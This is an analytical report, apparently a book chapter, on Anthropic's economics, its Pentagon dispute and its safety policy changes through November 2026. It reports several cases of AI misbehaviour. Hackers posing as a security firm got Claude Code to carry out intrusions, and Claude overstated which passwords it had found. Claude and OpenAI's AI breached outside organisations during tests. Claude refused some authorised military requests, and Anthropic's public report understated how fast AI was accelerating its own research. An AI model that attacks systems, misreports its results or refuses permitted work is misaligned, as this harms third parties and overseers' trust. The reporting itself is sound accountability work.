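In the first edition, 37 per cent of conversations were about software, and augmentation accounted for 57 per cent of use and automation for 43 per cent. About 36 per cent of occupations used Claude for at least a quarter of their tasks. By February 2026 that share of occupations had risen to about 49 per cent, and coding made up 35 per cent of chatbot use, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The occupation figures count tasks for which somebody used Claude, so they don't mean that Claude did a quarter of the work in half of all occupations.

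The share of automated use has fluctuated. Anthropic's *Economic Index* for September 2025 reported that the share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27 to 39 per cent. Automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time, as eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* noted, but augmentation was ahead again by November and edged up further by February. Experienced users were 8.7 percentage points less likely than newcomers to simply give Claude an instruction.

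For the latest edition, published in June 2026, Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users. Shinde reports in *35% Claude Users Expect AI To Shoulder Most Work Next Year* that more than 35 per cent expected AI to be able to do most of their work within a year, and that those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about their own pay and job security. About 93 per cent of conversations produced something the user could take away, such as a document, an explanation or software. On tasks from higher-paid occupations, Claude tended to work alongside people instead of replacing their effort.

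The Decoder's headline, *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, overstates the survey's findings. According to the article, 33 per cent of users thought AI could do between 30 and 60 per cent of their tasks, 14 per cent said 60 to 90 per cent, and about 4 per cent said all of them. So half of users thought AI could do at least 30 per cent of their work, but only 18 per cent thought it could do 60 per cent or more.

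The Index covers only people who use Claude, and programmers are heavily overrepresented among them. Claude sorts the conversations, so any mistake it makes consistently will appear in every edition. The Index also doesn't track what happens after a conversation ends. A programmer who delegates a task to Claude may then go home early, start another project or lose her job, and the Index would count the conversation as automation in each case.

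In January 2026, Anthropic's researchers lowered their forecast of how much AI could raise productivity. *The Decoder*'s "Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half" gives their earlier estimate, that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. But through the API, Claude succeeded on only about 60 per cent of tasks that would take a person under an hour, and 45 per cent of those over five hours. Allowing for failures cut the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, and allowing for essential tasks that AI can't speed up cut it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The same month, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might bring economic growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year. The forecasts are compatible because the researchers were studying the models of late 2025, while Amodei was writing about models that don't exist yet.

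### What is happening to young workers

Anthropic's economists also compared use of Claude with US employment data. City AM (2026) reports that they found no statistically significant rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI. But workers aged 22 to 25 were about 14 per cent less likely to start a job in those occupations than in 2022, though that result was only marginally significant.

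The best-known independent study had similar results. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from ADP, a large payroll company. In August 2025 they reported a 13 per cent relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, after allowing for shocks that hit whole companies. In their August 2026 update the gap was 19 per cent, though they found no widespread displacement.

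Morgan Frank and colleagues reached a different conclusion in January 2026, in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. Using unemployment insurance records, they found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Recent graduates had also already begun entering those jobs at lower rates. AI chatbots can't have caused a decline that began before anyone was using them, so something else must explain at least part of it, perhaps rising interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Those causes don't explain as easily why the gap was still growing in 2026. AI is probably making it harder for some young people to get started, but the effect so far is much smaller than the loss of half of all entry-level jobs.

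Interviews suggest that a larger effect may be found in hiring and contract work. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), economists talked to people at 58 American companies that use Claude. Only two had abolished a role and put someone out of work because of AI, but two-thirds had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026). Ten had hired more, mostly to introduce AI or support it. Nine had cut contractors. One financial company dropped well over a hundred contractors abroad, and American employment figures wouldn't include those losses.

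The sample wasn't random, and TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs* points out that it left out companies that had tried Claude and given up. It also says that only about 11 per cent of organisations reported reduced hiring, which conflicts with the figure of two-thirds in other accounts.

Anthropic has seen the same change in its own hiring. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Junior staff fell from 27 per cent of technical hires to 9 per cent after early 2025, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Total technical hiring grew, but unless it at least tripled, the number of juniors hired also fell. About a third of managers in machine learning said they were hiring less because of AI. Anthropic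 is an extreme case, since few employers use AI so heavily or grow so fast.

### The charge of marketing

Some people in Silicon Valley accuse Amodei of exaggerating AI's dangers to help his business. His forecasts do help it, because a warning that AI can replace junior staff also gives their employers a reason to buy it. One manager in the 2026 interviews described buying tokens instead of hiring people. The Decoder noted that "Machines of Loving Grace" came out while Anthropic was looking for investors. According to Mint, the company cited an estimate in its prospectus that AI would have an economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and said the estimate was probably too low.

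Amodei told CBS News that his concerns were genuine, that people could already verify some of what he said, and that the rest would depend on the future. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, he said he had become more outspoken because powerful systems were getting closer.

Anthropic's own publications are better evidence in Amodei's favor than his assurances. A company interested only in hype probably wouldn't have published the lower productivity estimate or the finding that unemployment hadn't risen. Anthropic was also less alarming about jobs when it had shares to sell. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, it told investors to expect disruption like that from earlier technologies, but "greater in magnitude". By contrast, Amodei had written in January that he would "bet pretty strongly against" AI following the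 usual path.

That difference might reflect legal caution or a wish to look like a normal company, but it still doesn't fit the theory that he warns about jobs to raise the share price. The forecast about code doesn't fit it either, because someone who was only trying to impress customers would have had little reason to set a deadline six months away.

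## China and the dispute with the Pentagon

If powerful AI is only a few years away, it matters a great deal which governments get it first. Dario Amodei thinks democracies should, and Anthropic's policies on China and the US military follow largely from that view. But he also thinks democracies could use AI against their own citizens, and that belief led to the company's worst dispute with any government.

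### The case for getting there first

In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would build AI quickly, keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment away from its rivals, and use AI to gain a military advantage. The coalition would also share the benefits of AI with countries that joined, until even its main adversaries had more to gain by cooperating.

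Chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to withhold. Ideas spread through papers and people who change jobs, but only a few companies can make the best chips. The US has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong and cheap model, Amodei wrote that AI smarter than nearly all people would take millions of chips to build. He argued that export controls would determine whether China could get that many.

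That April, Anthropic urged the US government to tighten the controls, and wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia, which loses sales because of the controls, called these stories "tall tales". When the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, Amodei compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company benefits from them whatever its motives.

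One objection is that the strategy speeds up the race Anthropic says it fears. If Chinese leaders believe that the US wants AI for military dominance, they have strong reason to hurry and to build their own chips. The physicist Max Tegmark called the entente strategy a delusion within days of Amodei's essay. He argued that nobody knows how to control AI that powerful, so the side that won the race would lose control of what it had built.

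Amodei replies that a lead gives democracies time to be careful. If American developers were nine months ahead of Chinese ones, they could spend most of that time on safety and still finish first. But a company only two months ahead of its nearest American rival can spend only two months on safety before that rival overtakes it. American developers can use the rest of the lead only if they slow down together, which helps explain why Amodei now wants a law. Without one, export controls might lengthen America's lead but make nobody more careful.

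### Chinese customers, hackers and rivals

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. In September 2025 it barred any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it doesn't sell, such as China and Russia, from using Claude. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could no longer buy it. Anthropic argued that governments like China's can force companies to hand over data or help intelligence services.

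An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. If that means $200 million to $400 million a year, the loss was equal to 4 to 8 per cent of run-rate revenue at the time. No law required the ban, so it counts in favour of the fifth premise of the founding argument, though the estimate is the company's own.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. It said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the attacks. The hackers told Claude it was working for a security firm on defensive tests, and split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, and collected passwords and data, though some of the passwords it claimed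 to have found didn't work. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six decisions per campaign.

Security researchers complained that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces that other defenders use to look for the same attackers. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company about who the attackers were and how much Claude did alone. Anthropic caught the hackers because it could monitor its own model, which supports its case for being at the frontier, but the hackers were using a tool Anthropic had built.

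Then, in February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | What it mainly wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and ways to answer politically sensitive questions that censors would accept |
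| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis and the use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |

The later stages of training don't always need much data, as the retraining of an early Opus 4.8 showed, so DeepSeek's total could still have been useful even though it was far smaller than MiniMax's. The three companies didn't immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment. Anthropic said it had identified them from internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other companies, but it didn't publish the underlying data.

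Elon Musk and others pointed out that Anthropic had itself trained models on pirated books. The comparison is awkward for the company, but it doesn't affect whether the accusation is true. Anthropic's stronger argument was that export controls are less effective than they seem if a developer with fewer chips can copy much of what Claude does.

### The contract and its two limits

Anthropic began working with the US military on the same theory. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude through the data company Palantir since November 2024, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. ("DoW" is the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) In 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and cleared Anthropic to support top-secret projects after 18 months of vetting. That July it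 signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million.

The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited two things:

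- mass surveillance of Americans, and
- lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person involved.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. For example, the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a profile of almost anyone.

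In *The Adolescence of Technology* that January, he had set out the general principle that democracies should use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

### The ultimatum

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, which would mean treating the company as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

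Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the label and wrote that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have made Amazon and Google choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, one of their largest customers.

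OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Amodei called its safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff, and later apologised for the tone. Sam Altman admitted the deal had looked rushed, and after public criticism OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance.

On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the memo justifying the Pentagon's formal label, called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". The Pentagon signed the label on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

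### Two laws, two courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 26 March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on commercial ties and one of the labels, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. The other label stayed in force because the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend it on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company mattered less than letting the military choose its AI suppliers during a war.

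The final rulings also went in opposite directions:

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does Anthropic qualify? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Trump's order, the ban on commercial ties and the first label are unlawful | The second label stands |

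Lin relied heavily on the government's own words. Michael's memo said the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin answered that the two limits had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and granted clearances.

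In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. The court accepted that the company's intentions were probably noble but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The court attributed the exclusion to the contract terms Anthropic had refused and rejected the claim of retaliation. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

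Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that she thought the majority had read the word "manipulate" in the statute more broadly than Congress meant. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

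The second label means that military contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. They can still use it in other work, and other federal agencies can still use it too. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven Smart System, the Palantir software that helps the military choose targets.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still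 pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch.

### Should a supplier limit lawful use?

The government's best argument is that a software company shouldn't be able to forbid lawful uses of its product, because voters elect the president and the Congress that writes the laws on war and surveillance, and nobody elected Amodei. This argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic is hostile. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on.

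The government also had practical worries. PJ Media reports that, according to the appeal record, Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, and it may have been, but no commander would want to depend on such a call.

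Anthropic answered that the military makes military decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes the company telling the Pentagon that its limits "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Anthropic also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The word "lawful" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the main American rules on autonomous weapons are in a Pentagon directive that the department can rewrite. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban such weapons.

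The government's argument is a good reason not to buy Claude, but a poor reason to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated business. A customer that wants no limits can choose a supplier that doesn't impose any, and Hegseth said he had several. The worry about hidden behaviour also applies to every large language model, including those of companies that accept all lawful uses, and a supplier that states its limits openly is arguably easier to plan around.

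### Venezuela and Iran

American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. In February The Wall Street Journal and Axios reported that the military had used Claude in the operation, through Palantir. Claude's role in it isn't publicly known. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation that press reports identified as the Venezuelan raid. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop it, and Amodei had already told the Pentagon that he had no objection.

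There is more evidence about the use of Claude against Iran. The US began its attack on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, while the military was still allowed to use Claude. The Washington Post reported that Maven, which had Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. In June a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei about a strike on a school in Minab that, according to Amnesty International, killed 156 people, including 120 children. He replied that Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike, but that such a use wouldn't have crossed the company's red lines.

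That answer shows how narrow the two limits are. Claude can help select people to kill as long as a person makes the final decision. Anthropic also can't see what the military asks Claude, so it could have enforced these contractual limits only if someone told it about a breach.

### What the refusal cost

The contract's full value of $200 million is about one day of Anthropic's revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic stood to lose far more through its other customers. It told Lin that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns, and one partner had replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. 1789 Capital, a venture firm linked to Donald Trump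 Jr., dropped a planned investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

According to CNA, Anthropic says the blacklisting has already cost it billions. That figure is hard to check and probably too high. The company's forecast to Lin assumed measures that she blocked 17 days after it sued, and the surviving label covers only work for the Pentagon. A rough guess for the loss in 2026 is between a few hundred million dollars and $2 billion. Even $2 billion would be no more than about 4 per cent of the year's revenue if the fourth quarter matches the third. Anthropic was also short of compute, so it could sell other customers some of the capacity that defence customers gave up. In the days after the refusal, Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps.

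Anthropic couldn't have known in February that the damage would be so limited. A $2 billion loss would have been a seventh of its run-rate revenue at the time, $14 billion, and the company also risked a ban on business with its own cloud partners. This is some of the strongest evidence for the fifth premise, because the customer was pressing Anthropic to give up its limits and rivals were ready to take the work.

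The dispute is weaker evidence for a race to the top. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and OpenAI tightened its contract in response to criticism. But no other major developer gave up Pentagon work to insist on the same two limits, and a rival would have less reason to try after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

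## The promise to pause, from 2023 to the delay of November 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave up a promise it had held to since 2023, that it would stop building more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. The promise had done a lot for the company's reputation. Pete Hegseth delivered his ultimatum the same day, and Anthropic kept its two limits on military use despite the Pentagon's threat.

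### The policy of 2023

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that could make a catastrophe substantially more likely, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon. The policy worked like this:

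1. Anthropic tests a model for dangerous abilities, at least every time its effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grows fourfold.
2. It compares the results with a capability threshold, which describes what a model must not be able to do without stronger protection.
3. If the model crosses the threshold, Anthropic adds security measures, so that thieves can't take the weights, and limits on use, so that customers can't misuse the model.
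4. If those safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic stops training or delays the release until they are.

In 2023, the company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of its models in that situation. Three years later, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the line back to Dario Amodei in a letter, which Mowshowitz reprinted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

Other leading developers soon published similar policies, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. This is probably the best example of rivals copying Anthropic, though publishing a policy is easy and governments helped the practice spread. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to write such a policy.

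Anthropic set its own thresholds, ran most of the tests itself and could change the rules. In October 2024 it added that if a competitor passed a threshold without proper safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the danger.

### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025. It couldn't rule out that the model crossed the threshold for biological weapons, though it hadn't confirmed this.

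Separate models called classifiers scanned customers' questions and Claude's answers, and blocked those that could help someone make such a weapon. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were 100 kilobytes a second (both invented figures), a thief would need almost four months to copy them, so security staff would have time to notice.

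The policy therefore changed how Anthropic released a risky model, although no law required the change. But the company had already loosened its rules. In 2023 it had promised that before training an ASL-3 model, it would define ASL-4 and design tests to warn when a model was getting close to that level. Obsolete reported that Anthropic released Opus 4 without publishing those detailed tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision.

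Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noticed another change, which Anthropic had made eight days before the release. The ASL-3 security standard no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights.

### What replaced the promise

Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that the risk of catastrophe was significant and that the company was ahead of its competitors. It could continue if it didn't have "a significant lead". American frontier developers are usually so closely matched that Anthropic may seldom have one.

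Jared Kaplan told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors continued. Anthropic warned in the new policy that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also explained that tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that a company couldn't achieve the strongest security on its own, and that Washington had turned against regulation. Kaplan's reason follows from the company's founding argument, since if a developer does good only by staying at the frontier, a promise to pause looks like a mistake.

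Critics answered that Anthropic had made the promise for just the time when competition would make it hard to keep. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME that the company was moving into "triage mode" because its methods for assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with its models. The timing also looks bad, because Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models that same month. Nobody has shown that the old rules would have forced it to pause, but it rewrote them just as that was becoming a practical question.

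In place of the promise, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every few months. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February risk report on AI doing AI research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, which METR thought had too small a sample and badly framed questions. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had actually made them 19 per cent slower. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Six months later, METR found that this was happening.

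### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. It gave access only to selected organisations, many of which maintain software that other people depend on, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had an equally good model. The old policy might have required a restriction like this, but Anthropic chose it under the new policy, which gave it much more freedom.

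Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with extra safeguards, to the public in June. Fable was then unavailable from 12 June to 1 July because of the government's concerns about security. Losing its best public model must have cost Anthropic sales, but it is weak evidence of the company's willingness to restrain itself, since the pressure came from outside.

### The breaches and the pauses that followed

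On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts open models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs, and on 30 July it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during misconfigured tests of the models' cyber abilities, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic declined to name the organisations.

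That works out at one organisation for every 47,000 runs. But a developer testing at this scale will regularly see rare failures, and these failures hurt people who had nothing to do with the tests.

Meta and Google reported similar breaches. Google disclosed its own in September, four months after they happened and after The Wall Street Journal had asked about them. Anthropic disclosed its breaches more quickly once it had found them, but it searched for them only after OpenAI's announcement. Some of the tests dated back to April.

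Anthropic then halted its outside cyber tests and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on models it meant to release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports. Both companies were making repairs after accidents, and each decided for itself when its repairs were finished.

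Sanders asked for more in his August letter, telling Amodei, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg to stand by their words and pause AI development. Six months before the letter, Anthropic had withdrawn the words he quoted. Even in 2023 those words might not have covered this case, because the policy tied a pause to dangerous abilities that the company couldn't safeguard, and Anthropic could argue that it had only set up some tests badly.

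### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

That summer, people from several AI companies signed an open letter asking for the means to slow development later if necessary. Some people wanted to stop at once. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued that nobody should be doing capabilities research at a frontier developer, and that this wasn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company that stops alone loses. He thought the situation was dangerous enough that stopping made sense whatever the others did, and that one company's decision to stop would make it easier for the rest to follow. Mowshowitz didn't agree yet, but wrote that he was much less sure than he had been two weeks before.

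Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He asked companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI faster than people can understand or control it. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the only one of the three proposals it could carry out alone.

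OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's AI company supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and President Trump opposed it. Altman soon said that "we do not mean 'stopping'", according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman reveals ‘two ways AI progress could go very badly’*. He also said that the companies' existing policies mainly covered the release of finished models, and that the industry needed tools for dangers that arise during a model's development, which is when the breaches had occurred.

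### The embedded evaluators

Anthropic let the first evaluators in a month later. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic has three tiers of access:

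| Tier | Access | Freedom to publish | Evaluator in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | Yes, but Anthropic can redact | None named |
| 3 | Roughly an employee's | Yes, but Anthropic can redact | METR |

Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a lot of control over what evaluators could publish, so METR's terms may have resulted from hard bargaining.

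Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR, which takes donations, accepts free use of AI companies' models but no payment from them. In 2023, under an earlier name, METR helped develop the idea behind the Responsible Scaling Policy, which makes it a knowledgeable judge but not a complete outsider. The companies still choose their own evaluators.

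In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the arrangement but objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". There is one METR evaluator for about every 880 Anthropic employees. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell pointed out that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners.

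### METR's review

METR's best-known finding came from a separate project, which had begun before Amodei's pledge. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw figures for training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and the test scores of unreleased models. METR published the result on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

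The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It compared how fast the score of Anthropic's best models grew before and after October 2025.

| What METR compared | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
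| All developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 or 3 |

The estimates other than METR's main one come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would make later growth look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

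Outsiders couldn't have found the full speed-up themselves, because much of the evidence came from three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the estimate of 1.7 times that Anthropic published in its technical document for Haiku 5.5 didn't include the newest models.

METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Its best guess was that the use of AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and the effects of the causes add together, Anthropic would still be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

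In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but it doesn't contradict the figure of two. Suppose AI does a share $s$ of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. The whole job then goes

$\dfrac{1}{(1-s)+s/12}$

times as fast, which equals 2 when $s$ is about 55 per cent.

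The review has limits. The index covers well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Growth before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR saw no serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

Readers also have to take much of it on trust, because METR submitted about 100 pages and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees how Anthropic applies its scaling policy, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development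 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The argument is reasonable, but withholding the causes also protects Anthropic's trade secrets.

METR's access exposed one gap between Anthropic's public and private reports. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public statement was technically defensible, but METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

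The figure matters because the scaling policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it. McCandlish promised the company would publish its own assessment within weeks. He owned Anthropic shares worth about $20 billion at that month's offering price.

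### The steps of 30 November

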